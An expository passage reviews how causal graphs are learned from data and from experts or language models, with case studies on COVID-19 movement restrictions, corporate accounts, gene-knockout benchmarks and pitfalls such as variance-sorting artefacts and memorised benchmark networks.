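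Four variables allow 543 graphs and ten allow more than a billion billion, so these algorithms rarely try them all. Hill climbing changes one arrow at a time for as long as the score rises. It can stop at a graph that no single change improves, even if a much better one is several changes away. Tabu search sometimes accepts a worse graph to get past this. Hybrid algorithms use independence tests to narrow down the possible arrows and then search by score.

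A third family of methods, which includes LiNGAM, restricts the noise. DirectLiNGAM, a later version, uses the same test of prediction errors to find a variable that no other variable causes. It puts this variable first, removes its influence from the rest and repeats the search. If LiNGAM's assumptions hold, it can direct every arrow this way.

Most of these algorithms assume causal sufficiency, and the first two families also need faithfulness or something similar.

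### A policy question about COVID-19

In *Econometric vs. Causal structure learning for time-series data*, Petrungaro and Constantinou (2026) used learned graphs to ask whether restricting people's movements would reduce infections. Their data covered 866 days in the UK, from January 2020 to June 2022. The 45 variables included new cases, hospital patients, vaccinations, school closures and journeys on the London Underground. They used a time-series model to fill in the missing values, which made up about 14% of the data.

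The researchers built four graphs using econometric methods, which draw an arrow from a past value of one variable to the current value of another if the two are still related after allowing for other variables. They built a fifth from the arrows that at least three of these methods had found. They also ran eleven structure learning algorithms, one of which failed to produce a graph, leaving 15 graphs in total. Every arrow had to run from the past to the present, so the algorithms only had to determine which arrows existed.

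Twelve of the variables measured movement and contact, such as restaurant bookings and working from home, and three measured infections. Each graph therefore had 36 possible effects, making 540 across all the graphs. For each effect, Petrungaro and Constantinou set the movement variable to "low" instead of "high" and calculated how much this changed the probability of a high infection figure the next day.

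Of the 540 effects, 513 were exactly zero because the graph had no path from the movement variable to the infection variable. The other 27 came from the five graphs with the most arrows:

| Method | Arrows in the graph | Arrows from movement to infections | Effects with good coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAR (regression) | 511 | 7 | 0 |
| LASSO (regression) | 463 | 7 | 0 |
| Tabu search | 171 | 6 | 4 |
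| Hill climbing | 170 | 6 | 4 |
| James–Stein (partial correlation) | 161 | 1 | 0 |
| The other ten | 61 to 109 | 0 | 0 |

An effect passed the coverage check if, under both settings, at least 95% of the model's probability fell on combinations of parent values that had occurred in the data. Only eight passed, and these were the same four effects found by both hill climbing and tabu search, which produced almost identical graphs.

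Less working from home should increase infections, and less movement of other kinds should reduce them. Eighteen of the 27 effects have the expected sign. For a fall in working from home, hill climbing predicts that the probability of high new cases rises by 1.2 percentage points, while LAR predicts that it falls by 16.0. Little data supports LAR's figure. With working from home set to "high", 72% of the model's probability fell on combinations that never occurred in the 866 days, and the software fills in default values for those combinations.

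All eight effects that passed have the expected sign. Less working from home raises the probability of high new infections by 1.7 points, in addition to the rise in new cases. Fewer visits to grocers and pharmacies lower the two probabilities by 0.04 and 0.14 points. But good coverage does not rule out confounding. Lockdown rules and public alarm affected both where people worked and how the virus spread, and a graph that leaves out part of this influence will give the wrong effect.

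One day is also a short time for a restriction to work, since people usually test positive several days after catching the virus. Petrungaro and Constantinou therefore allowed the graphs to include up to 7, 14, 17 or 21 days of history. The number of one-day effects fell from 27 to 15, 7, 4 and 8 respectively, and none of them passed the coverage check. In the 14-day graphs, no effect at any delay from one to fourteen days passed it either. They concluded that such graphs are not ready for policy use without further assumptions and checks.

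### How an almost empty graph can score well

Petrungaro and Constantinou also compared the learned graphs with a reference graph of 180 arrows, based on expert knowledge from an earlier study. They used the structural Hamming distance, which here counts the additions and removals of arrows needed to turn one graph into the other. A lower distance is supposed to mean a better graph.

Fast-IAMB, an algorithm based on independence tests, had the lowest distance of the 15 graphs, yet it had recovered only two of the 180 reference arrows. LASSO recovered 50 but had a distance more than twice as large. Splitting the distance into missing and extra arrows shows why:

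| Graph | Arrows | Also in the reference | Missing | Extra | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LASSO | 463 | 50 | 130 | 413 | 543 |
| Fast-IAMB | 62 | 2 | 178 | 60 | 238 |
| A graph with no arrows | 0 | 0 | 180 | 0 | 180 |

A graph with no arrows would have scored better than all 15 on this measure, because most possible arrows are absent from the reference and an algorithm does well by proposing very few. Choosing 62 of the 3,025 possible arrows at random would have recovered about four of the reference arrows on average, twice as many as Fast-IAMB did. A low distance is therefore not evidence of success. Missing the reference arrows is not proof of error, though, because the reference may itself be wrong.

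The BIC was no better as a guide to the policy question. A hybrid algorithm called RSMAX2 produced the best-scoring graph at every length of history, but with one day of history its graph had no arrow from movement to infections. The two graphs with well-covered effects had some variables with as many as 14 parents, so they scored worse than all the others except those from LASSO and LAR.

### Corporate decisions at US firms

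In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) measured the properties of one dataset that affect whether an algorithm's assumptions hold. When an algorithm does badly on real data, researchers usually just list the assumptions that might have failed. The dataset covers 2,901 public firms over 31 quarters and records 71 types of corporate action, such as a plan to close part of the business, and 11 items from the firms' accounts, such as revenue and equity.

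Three annotators used accounting knowledge, without seeing the data, to judge whether each action directly affects each item, meaning by a route that does not pass through another recorded variable. They classed 222 pairs as direct, 429 as not direct and 130 as uncertain, and the scoring excluded the uncertain pairs. The labels are expert judgements that no experiment confirmed, and all three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs.

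Each algorithm ranked the pairs by how strongly it linked them. Its score is the chance that, for the same action, it ranks a direct pair above one that is not direct, so guessing scores 0.5. Jonnalagedda and colleagues used the labels themselves to choose each method's best settings, which biases the scores upward. Even so, the structure learning methods scored between 0.528 and 0.700. Cross-correlation, which measures whether an item tends to move after an action and ignores every other variable, scored 0.824.

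These scores are hard to interpret because some items have far more direct links than others. Ranking each pair only by how often the annotators had linked its item to *other* actions, with no financial data at all, scored 0.860. The study therefore made two corrections. It subtracted the score that each method got when every firm's actions were moved by at least five quarters, which breaks any real link in time. It also ranked the actions for each item separately, so that knowing the item gives no advantage:

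| Method | Score within each action | Excess over shifted data | Score within each item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.237 | 0.643 |
| LiNGAM for repeated measurements | 0.700 | 0.057 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+ (independence tests) | 0.650 | 0.091 | 0.548 |
| Linear Granger test (prediction from the past) | 0.620 | 0.069 | 0.579 |
| DYNOTEARS (score) | 0.528 | 0.032 | 0.501 |

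Cross-correlation still ranks first after both corrections, though its lead over the Granger test within items is smaller than the margin of error. PCMCI+ was too slow to tune fully and could condition on only two variables at a time, so its result does not show what the unrestricted algorithm would achieve.

Several properties of the data help to explain the low scores, and an analyst could measure all of them before running any algorithm:

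| Property | In this dataset | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare actions | 40 of the 71 types occur too seldom for a reliable test of an effect of 0.1 standard deviations | A simple test detects 31% of direct pairs in the quarter with the rarest actions, against 80% in the quarter with the most frequent |
| Bundled actions | The typical action shares its quarter with another 89% of the time | It is hard to separate their effects |
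| Extreme values | The top 1% of records carry 27% to 76% of each item's sum of squares | A few firms dominate the estimates |
| Persistence | Five of the 11 items behave almost like random walks | Almost 90,000 records carry the information of between 3,645 and 58,452 independent ones |

Rare actions and extreme values cause problems for any method, including cross-correlation. Unlike cross-correlation, structure learning also tries to distinguish direct effects from indirect ones, usually by conditioning on other variables. Jonnalagedda and colleagues tested this step separately for items such as income and cash flow. They took each item's parents from the expert graph instead of having an algorithm find them. If the graph is right and complete, conditioning on those parents should leave only the direct associations.

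Conditioning on the variables the experts had named lowered the score of a simple test from 0.647 to 0.533. It cut the direct associations roughly in half, mostly because firms often take several actions in the same quarter and each absorbs part of another's effect. But between 64% and 83% of the other associations that the test had detected remained. The expert graph may lack some parents, or unrecorded causes may affect both the actions and the accounts. In either case, an algorithm that conditioned on exactly the variables the experts had named would still have performed poorly.

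### Simulated data that give the answer away

Algorithms often look much better in the papers that introduce them, where researchers typically generate data from a graph they have chosen and check whether the algorithm recovers that graph. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that such data can accidentally reveal the causal order. In a typical simulation, each variable is the sum of its parents' effects and its own noise, so variance tends to increase along the arrows. In a chain X → Y → Z where every effect has strength 1 and every noise term has variance 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance gives the right order without any causal reasoning.

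Reisach and colleagues built a baseline that orders variables by increasing variance, then uses regression to choose each variable's parents from those earlier in the order. On commonly used simulations, it matched several algorithms that had seemed remarkably good. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, those algorithms could no longer find the true graph or even its equivalence class. Real variables come in arbitrary units, so success that depends on variances may not carry over to real data. Rescaling doesn't fully fix the simulations, because it leaves a pattern in the correlations that an algorithm could still exploit.

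### The case for testing against interventions

Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019), in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, argued that researchers should test algorithms on real systems by comparing predicted effects with the results of actual interventions. They surveyed 111 papers on causal modelling from computer science conferences and workshops between 2014 and 2018. Of the 91 that included an evaluation, 74 used synthetic data, and only six compared effects under intervention on real data.

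They object that structural distance counts every wrong arrow equally. In the inspection graph, adding an unnecessary arrow from I to A is one error and leaves the forecast for visits unchanged. Reversing the arrow from R to I is also one error, but it changes the estimated effect from a benefit of 4.4 percentage points to a harm of 8.5. An algorithm that found the right equivalence class from the inspection records and picked one of its three graphs at random would have one arrow wrong on average, but would get the sign of the effect wrong two times in three.

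Gentzel and colleagues preferred the total variation distance between the predicted distribution and the true one, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the absolute error in the predicted probability. If the true accident rate under universal inspection is 14.3% and the graph predicts 20.7%, the distance is 0.064. In their simulations with random graphs, this measure was very weakly related to structural distance. In *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions*, Garant (2016) had reported a similar mismatch on both real and synthetic data.

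They also showed how to get real data with known effects. In one experiment they ran the same queries on a Postgres database under different settings, so they knew how each setting affected each query. They then kept the results for just one setting per query, chosen partly by the query's features, to imitate the records of an administrator who picks settings to suit the job. They could then train an algorithm on these records and check its forecasts against the full results. The algorithms ranked differently on the real Postgres data than on synthetic data modelled on it.

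### Results from gene experiments

Biology offers the largest tests because experimenters can switch off genes one at a time. Maathuis and colleagues reported an early success with yeast in *Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data* (2010). They predicted causal effects from 63 samples of unmodified yeast and checked the predictions against 234 strains, each with one gene knocked out.

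Their method, IDA, accounts for Markov equivalence. *Joint estimation of causal effects from observational and intervention gene expression data* explains that IDA uses the PC algorithm to find an equivalence class, then calculates bounds on each effect from the graphs in that class. The smallest absolute value gives a lower bound on the size of the effect. For inspections, the three graphs gave −4.4, +8.5 and +13.4 points, so the bound would be 4.4 points.

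Among its 5,000 highest-ranked effects, IDA identified the strongest tenth of the experimental effects better than standard regression methods did. A ranking like this helps a biologist decide which gene to knock out next. A ministry also has to know the sign of an effect and its approximate size.

*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a much larger test, built from experiments on two lines of human cells, K562 and RPE1. Each dataset has about 163,000 cells. In most of them, experimenters had reduced the activity of one gene, covering 622 genes in the first line and 383 in the second. Nobody knows the true graph, so the benchmark checks each learned graph against cells that were not used to learn it. Where the graph has an arrow from gene A to gene B, the benchmark measures how far B's activity shifts when experimenters suppress A. Where the graph has no path from A to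 B, it measures how often B changes anyway, which is called the false omission rate. Even a perfect graph would have a rate of about 5%, because the statistical test gives false alarms that often.

Methods that used data from interventions did no better than those that learned only from undisturbed cells, even though such data should help an algorithm work out which way the arrows point. GIES, which extends a score-based method called GES to interventions, did not outperform GES. GRNBoost, a prediction method with no basis in causal theory, ranked first overall for K562, and the variance-sorting baseline ranked first for RPE1.

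Part of the reason is that most methods could not handle all the genes at once. Chevalley and colleagues therefore split the genes into groups and joined the results, which leaves out common causes that fall in another group. Genes also regulate one another in loops, which a directed acyclic graph cannot represent. The first measure is also limited, because a shift in B does not show whether A acts on B directly.

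*The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) describes the public contest that followed. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* reports that empirical approaches developed for the benchmark outperformed the earlier methods based on causal theory. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes using a model to predict the results of experiments that nobody had run. Adding these predictions to the data lowered the false omission rate of leading methods from the contest.

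Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *PACER*, introduced an algorithm that searches only graphs without loops and can process all the genes together. They reran many of the older methods alongside it:

| Method | Average shift, RPE1 (higher is better) | False omissions, RPE1 | Average shift, K562 (higher is better) | False omissions, K562 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance sorting | 0.157 | 11.0% | 0.161 | 17.2% |
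| GES (no interventions) | 0.145 | 15.4% | 0.163 | 19.2% |
| GIES (with interventions) | 0.144 | 15.2% | 0.152 | 18.4% |
| DCDI-G (neural network) | 0.194 | 14.2% | 0.183 | 18.4% |
| PACER, version with an exact formula and biological constraints | 0.213 | 14.8% | 0.183 | 19.0% |

PACER's arrows correspond to larger effects in RPE1 cells. In K562 cells, it matched DCDI-G and ran in under a minute, while DCDI-G took nearly six hours. Part of the gain came from prior knowledge, because this version of PACER allows arrows only out of genes known to regulate others. But variance sorting still missed the fewest effects in both cell lines.

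Predicting the result of an intervention that the algorithm has not seen is a harder test and closer to a policy forecast. Viñas Torné and colleagues tried this with another dataset of nearly a thousand genes and 248 interventions, and PACER's predictions were more accurate than those of three other graph-learning methods. They did not compare PACER with a simple predictor that uses no graph. Jonnalagedda and colleagues cite studies of similar predictions in which simple baselines matched deep learning models until other researchers recalibrated the measures of success.

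Another weakness is that most algorithms return one graph without indicating how certain each arrow is. Han, Vo and Brown (2025), in *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data*, presented a method that gives each arrow a probability, and applied it to 521 genes. The method starts from the measured total effect of each gene on every other and works back to the direct effects that would produce it. However, it requires at least one intervention on every variable. A ministry with that much experimental data would already know the effect of each single policy, and would need the graph mainly to predict the effects of combinations.

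### Choosing an algorithm without agreed standards

The algorithms rest on different assumptions, and researchers usually cannot tell from the data which assumptions hold. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) argue that the field has no shared standards for comparing such assumptions, so researchers follow convention in deciding which ones to take seriously.

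Covariance-faithfulness is similar to faithfulness but concerns partial correlations. It assumes that a partial correlation is zero only where the graph implies it. Either assumption is enough to identify the equivalence class, and neither implies the other. The usual argument that violations have measure zero supports both equally, yet researchers treat faithfulness as fundamental and have paid little attention to covariance-faithfulness.

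They are also sceptical of the usual mathematical guarantee that an algorithm will find the right answer as the amount of data grows without limit. A researcher can give any new algorithm this guarantee by running GES alongside it and returning whichever graph scores better. The guarantee is therefore little indication of how the algorithm performs on a real dataset.

Their main experiment shows that which algorithm does better can depend on the benchmark. They simulated datasets with 50 variables and 1,000 records, using non-normal noise so that DirectLiNGAM's assumptions held. They compared it with FLOP, a score-based algorithm that can find only the equivalence class, so they picked a member of that class at random. FLOP did better on random graphs. Such graphs have many colliders, so their equivalence classes are small and a random pick gets few arrows wrong. They then used chains, in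 which each variable causes the next and there are no colliders. FLOP still found the right links, but each class now had 50 members, and DirectLiNGAM did better.

Further changes to the simulations affected each algorithm differently:

| Change in the simulated data | FLOP | DirectLiNGAM | Variance sorting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More arrows in random graphs | much worse | stable | stable |
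| Noise closer to normal | stable | much worse | stable |
| Stronger effects along a chain | stable | stable | better |

Kugler and colleagues do not think researchers can solve this by designing a neutral benchmark, because they conjecture that removing one bias always introduces another. For example, rescaling the variables removes the clue that Reisach and colleagues found, but it also pushes the simulated models closer to violating faithfulness. Kugler and colleagues also question whether the clue is always an artefact, since some real data may share it. They recommend varying each assumption gradually, reporting where an algorithm starts to fail, and treating the choice of benchmark as an assumption that users can dispute.

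The experiments cover only linear models without hidden common causes, and the conjecture remains unproved. But an analyst can apply the same advice to a single policy question. For the COVID-19 study, the analyst would simulate 866 days of data from several plausible graphs, with a known effect of movement on infections and realistic gaps in the data. The analyst would then run each algorithm on the simulated data. If an algorithm usually found no effect in these simulations, finding none in the real data would give a government almost no evidence about whether restrictions work.

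## Graphs and probabilities supplied by experts and language models

A policy model needs some information that no dataset contains. The inspectorate has no records of a year with 10,000 visits, so it cannot calculate how many managers would adopt measures when inspectors are in a hurry. But it can ask the inspectors what they expect. Analysts call this elicitation, and they use it for graphs as well as for table entries. Researchers have recently tried asking the same questions of language models, which are programs trained to predict text and so have learned much of what people have written about causes and effects.

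### Asking people

The analyst first agrees with the experts on the variables and their values. "High risk" has to mean the same thing to everyone, so they might define it as any site with furnaces, presses or toxic chemicals.

Next, the analyst adds the arrows by asking what directly influences each variable. The analyst then checks every pair without an arrow by asking whether changing one variable would affect the other if everything else stayed fixed. This second round is needed because people may forget an arrow, and omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than including one.

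The experts then fill in the tables row by row. They usually find it easier to answer "Of 100 high-risk sites with measures, how many would have an accident this year?" than to give a probability. The direction of the question also matters. In the inspection records, 80% of high-risk sites receive a visit, but 72.7% of visited sites are high-risk. In *ANCHOR*, Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for the probability of an outcome given a factor, and use the answer to approximate the probability of the factor given the outcome. These probabilities are equal only if the factor and the outcome are equally common.

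Finally, the analyst calculates a figure from the tables that the experts can check against what they know. For example, the inspection tables imply that 15.9% of all sites have an accident each year. If the experts know that the true figure is nearer 5%, at least one entry in the tables is wrong.

### How many numbers, and a shortcut

For each combination of the parents' values, a variable's probability table needs one fewer number than the variable has possible values. A yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no parents therefore needs four numbers, one with five parents needs 32, and one with ten needs 1,024. At two minutes per number, an expert would take about 34 hours to fill in the last table.

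Noisy-OR is a common shortcut for yes-or-no variables. It assumes that each cause, when present, has its own independent chance of producing the effect. The effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

P(no effect) = (1 − p₀) × ∏ (1 − pᵢ), multiplying over the causes that are present

Here pᵢ is the chance that cause i produces the effect, and p₀, the leak, is the chance that something outside the model does. With ten causes, this requires 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

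The saving can be expensive if the causes reinforce one another. Suppose the ministry treats high risk and the lack of measures as two separate causes of accidents. Low-risk sites with measures have accidents in 5% of cases, which gives the leak. High risk alone raises the rate to 20%, and a lack of measures alone raises it to 10%. For high-risk sites without measures, noisy-OR then gives

1 − (0.80 × 0.90) / 0.95 = 24.2%

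The correct figure is 40%, because measures prevent far more accidents where the work is dangerous. With 24.2% in the table, a visit to a high-risk site would appear to lower its chance of an accident by 1.7 percentage points instead of 8. At £30,000 per accident, that reduction is worth about £500, less than the £1,000 cost of the visit, so the ministry would stop inspecting foundries. Asking the experts for this extra row would have exposed the problem.

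### When experts disagree

Suppose three inspectors estimate what share of visited sites would adopt measures in a year with 10,000 visits. Their estimates of 80%, 70% and 50% give accident rates of 13.2%, 14.3% and 16.5%. The average estimate gives 14.7%, which is below the present 15.9%. Reporting only the average would hide that one inspector's estimate implies the policy would raise the accident rate.

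It is safer to record each answer separately, with its reasons, and to run the forecast once for each expert. The reasons may resolve the disagreement. For example, the third inspector may have assumed that the ministry would not hire anyone, while the others assumed that it would. Collecting the answers before the group meets also helps keep the most senior person from influencing everyone else's figures. If the experts disagree about an arrow, the analyst can keep both graphs and report a forecast from each.

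Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy because researchers rarely know the true graph. In the study of US firms described earlier, all three annotators agreed on fewer than half of the links it classed as direct. *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (Rahul and Chowdhury, 2026) cites Guinhouya's review of 102 studies that used Bayesian networks in project management. The review concluded that relying on experts for the probabilities made the networks unreliable, and that the studies did little to assess their quality.

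To check an elicited probability, an analyst needs records of the same cases, and with enough records the analyst would not have needed to elicit it. A partial remedy is to include some questions whose answers are in the records. If inspectors estimate adoption at the present workload at 90% when the recorded rate is 70%, their estimate for the higher workload deserves less trust.

### A whole graph from one query

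The language models in the studies below date from early 2026 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones. The scores apply to the models tested and are not an upper limit on what current models can do.

*Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptBN, a method that asks a language model for a complete graph in a single query. The prompt gives each variable's name, description and distribution. The model must return the graph both as a list of parents for each variable and as a list of arrows. A program checks that the two lists match and that the graph contains no loops, and repeats the query if either check fails.

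They mainly used OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and averaged five valid answers for each network. In a second method, ReActBN, a program scores every possible change of one arrow against 100 records, and GPT-4.1 (April 2025) chooses among the best-scoring changes. The table gives the structural Hamming distance from the published graph, so lower is better:

| Network | o3, no data | Best of six data-only algorithms, 100 records | GPT-4.1 with scores, 100 records |
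| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asia | 0.0 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Cancer | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Child | 21.6 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Insurance | 35.6 | 48.9 | 40.2 |
| Alarm | 41.8 | 42.7 | 35.4 |
| Hailfinder | 76.8 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| blockchain | 15.2 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| covid | 45.0 | 29.0 | 32.8 |
| disputed3 | 15.6 | 30.8 | 12.2 |

The last three networks are recent, so the models' training data is less likely to include them. On two of them, the best data-only algorithm beat o3. A hundred records is also very little data for the algorithms. With 250 records, simple hill climbing reached 38.0 on Alarm and 17.0 on Child, both better than o3's results without data.

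Some of these scores are poor in absolute terms. Alarm has 46 arrows, so a graph with no arrows would score 46, not much worse than o3's score. Hailfinder has 66 arrows, so an empty graph would score better than all three entries in its row.

The choice of model mattered a great deal on Alarm, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.2, GPT-4o 32.0 and o3-pro 44.8, although o3-pro was the strongest reasoner of OpenAI's models in the test. It mattered less on the covid network, where all nine models that Zhang and colleagues tried scored between 39.8 and 46.8.

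The distance also doesn't count the errors that matter most for a policy, because Zhang and colleagues convert the graphs to their Markov equivalence classes before comparing them. A model that drew the inspection graph with an arrow from inspection to risk would get a perfect score of zero, even though its graph would imply that inspections cause accidents.

### Effect sizes for a given graph

A language model may give the right direction for a causal arrow but the wrong strength for the effect. Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear-LLM-SCM*, using seven published graphs with linear effects. For each variable with parents, they described the variable and its parents in a prompt, including units and ranges, and asked for an equation. They then compared the coefficients with the published ones, which other researchers had estimated from data.

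The researchers ran each of four models 25 times on each of seven graphs. On an error measure where 0 is a perfect match, GPT-5.4 scored 0.11 for a graph about food security but 1.96 for one about consumer spending. GPT-5.4 had the lowest error on three graphs, Gemini 2.5 Flash on another three, and Llama 3.3 70B on one.

The three larger models gave different answers from run to run, even at the setting meant to make their output repeatable. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, almost always gave the same answer but was usually less accurate, so consistency doesn't show that an answer is correct. Stating concentrations in nanomoles instead of micromoles also changed the accuracy, sometimes improving it, though the chemistry was the same.

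Yamaoka and colleagues also added a false arrow to the spending graph, in four different places:

| Model | Error, original graph | Error with a false arrow (range over four versions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.00 | 1.24 to 1.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.55 | 1.70 to 2.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.05 | 2.06 to 2.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.96 | 0.90 to 1.74 |

Three of the models did worse every time, while GPT-5.4 did better every time. GPT-5.4's result is hard to explain if its estimates were based on knowledge of the effects. Yamaoka and colleagues advise against using such estimates from language models for clinical decisions.

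### A survey of simulated respondents

Rahul and Chowdhury used a language model to fill in the probability tables of a network with eight variables. The network models whether people in India with diabetes intend to consult an Ayurvedic doctor. They based the graph on psychological theory. The tables need 99 numbers, including 54 for a single variable with four parents.

Gemini 2.5 Flash first wrote 100 profiles of imaginary customers, such as a 32-year-old software engineer from Bengaluru. It then answered for each customer in turn, giving probabilities for every row of every table. The 86 rows required 8,601 queries, which took about two hours and cost roughly $6. For each entry, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers and averaged the rest.

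The finished network can estimate both how intention differs between groups of customers and how a policy would change it. Among simulated customers who feel very able to follow the treatment, 83.7% have a high intention to consult, against 53.4% overall. If a campaign gave everyone that confidence, the overall figure would rise only to 54.4%, because in this network attitude affects both confidence and intention. Among customers strongly influenced by family and friends, only 43.0% have a high intention, but imposing strong influence on everyone would raise the overall figure to 60.9%.

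Nobody has compared these figures with data from real customers. The researchers drew 100,000 cases from the network and re-estimated the tables from them, but those cases contain only what Gemini had supplied. They also report that seven of eleven predictions from psychological theory held in the network, though their text and results table list different failures. Gemini may have learned the same theories from its training text, so this agreement is weak evidence about customers.

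Averaging the answers from 100 profiles reduces only the errors that differ between profiles. If all the answers share an error of 5 points and individual answers vary around that by 10 points, the average varies by 1 point but is still 5 points off. One model wrote all 100 sets of answers, so a shared error is likely. Rahul and Chowdhury suggest surveying models from several providers and using the results as initial estimates to update with real data.

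### The case for keeping language models out of the decision

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality*, argue that a language model should never determine whether an arrow exists or which way it points. They would let it speed up an algorithm's search, as long as the algorithm chooses the final graph based on the data.

Their theoretical argument is that a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, while a causal graph predicts each variable from its parents. This difference proves little, because we can factor any probability distribution in any order, as the example of the coins and the detector showed, and the words in a sentence about rain are not the variables in a graph about rain. Text written one word at a time can still contain causal claims, as textbooks do.

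Their experiments are more persuasive, though the models are old. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and Falcon-40B on texts that described causes. Some did markedly worse when the effect came before the cause in a sentence, and all did worse when irrelevant material separated the two. Given 100 records of three variables, the models identified correlations and conditional dependencies little better than chance once the numbers had many digits.

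How researchers query a language model can matter as much as which model they use. Wu and colleagues report a distance of 406.4 for GPT-4o on the Alarm network (their text calls the model GPT-4). With Zhang and colleagues' single query, GPT-4o's distance was 32.0 on the same network. The two teams measure distance slightly differently, but that cannot explain such a large gap.

When a language model's opinion is a genuine probability, Bayes' rule requires adding it to an algorithm's score as a prior. Being 90% sure of an arrow adds ln 9, or 2.2 points, to its score. With 10,000 records, the BIC deducts 4.6 points for each extra table entry, so the data would easily outweigh a wrong opinion about whether a link exists. Wu and colleagues also object to adding the opinion to the score because the two have different scales. This objection holds when researchers turn a model's answers into points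 by an arbitrary rule. Wu and colleagues tried such scores on 14 networks with priors from GPT-4, and the scores rejected few of the wrong priors.

In *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) build one graph with a language model and another from data, keep the arrows that both contain, and score the disputed ones. The score adds the language model's opinion to two measures of fit to the data. The opinion counts for more if the model gives consistent answers when asked repeatedly. All three terms are standardised to put them on the same scale, but this also stops the data's contribution from growing as records accumulate, so a wrong opinion keeps about the same weight however much data there is.

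Even in the supporting role that Wu and colleagues recommend, a language model can affect which causal links the graph contains. In their example, it removes unlikely pairs of variables before the search begins. Unless a later step can restore a pair, removing it amounts to assuming that neither variable directly causes the other.

### The case for using them as fallible experts

*From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use an expert's guess without letting it override the data. The PC algorithm removes a link as soon as one test finds independence. With few records, that finding may be wrong, so a true link that must pass many tests may be lost. If each test had a 5% chance of this error, independently of the others, a true link would survive four tests 81% of the time but ten tests only 60%.

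Removing false links early means fewer tests for the true ones. Guess2Graph therefore starts by testing the links that the expert doubts, and it still removes a link only on the basis of a test result. A bad guess can make the results worse when data are scarce, but as records accumulate the algorithm finds the right links whatever the expert said. Hiremath and colleagues also proved that, on average, one version of the algorithm does at least as well with an expert who is right more than half the time as it does when it tests links in random order. The proof assumes that the expert's errors are independent, which is doubtful for a language model that misinterprets a variable and so gets all of that variable's links wrong.

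A test of Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) used 100 records of 11 proteins in human cells, known as the Sachs dataset. Results were scored by F1, which combines the share of proposed links that are right with the share of true links found. Claude's guesses improved this version's F1 score by 15%, putting it about ten points ahead of the methods without an expert.

Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, give the expert a larger role. They run eight structure learning algorithms and accept any link that more than half of them find. The expert decides on links that only a minority find, and on the direction of any link where fewer than 90% of the algorithms agree. Their main experiments use a simulated expert who judges 70% of links and 90% of directions correctly. With clean data, the method had a significantly higher F1 score than tabu search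 in 23 of 28 settings.

They then put the questions to GPT-5 nano (August 2025):

| Network | Correct on direction | Correct on whether a causal link exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia | 100.0% | 68.4% |
| Sports | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| SimSUM (respiratory disease) | 100.0% | 76.0% |
| Property | 83.9% | 43.9% |
| Alarm | 82.8% | 52.2% |
| Average | 93.3% | 66.4% |

This division of labour suits the inspectorate's problem, because the records often cannot establish the direction of a causal link. But the data then cannot correct the expert's mistakes. On Alarm, even with 100,000 records, the method's F1 score was 0.74 with GPT-5 nano and 0.82 with the simulated expert.

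Guess2Graph avoids this risk because it uses the expert's graph only to order its tests, never to set the direction of an arrow. If one expert says that risk attracts inspectors and another says that inspectors create risk, the final graph will be the same with enough data. Both links involving inspection will have no direction, so the estimated effect of visiting every site could still be −4.4, +8.5 or +13.4 points. Data can correct an expert about whether two variables are linked, but not about the direction of a link when equivalent graphs differ on it. To settle those directions, a ministry needs dates, an experiment or a reason it can defend, whoever suggested the arrow.

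### Have the models memorised the answers?

Networks such as Asia and Alarm have appeared in papers and software manuals for decades, so a language model that reproduces one may have memorised the graph rather than worked out which variables affect which. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) describes tests in which models reconstruct parts of published graphs. The results strongly suggest that models have memorised the widely used ones.

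Batool and colleagues gave each model only a dataset's name and its paper's title, and asked for the variables. The models recalled far more of Sachs than of the other datasets, so the study reports the Sachs results separately. Sachs is also the only real dataset on which Hiremath and colleagues tried Claude. When Tench and Demeester checked GPT-5 nano, it recalled the Asia network but little or nothing of the others. Its perfect scores on causal direction for Sports and SimSUM are therefore better evidence of general knowledge than its score on Asia.

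Zhang and colleagues conclude that memory does not explain their results. When they gave o3 only the names of the variables, its distance rose from 76.8 to 118.7 on Hailfinder and from 21.6 to 27.3 on Child. But it still reproduced Asia exactly, and its distance on Alarm rose only from 41.8 to 43.8. A model that has memorised a graph needs only the names to recall it, so the test cannot rule out memory for Asia and Alarm.

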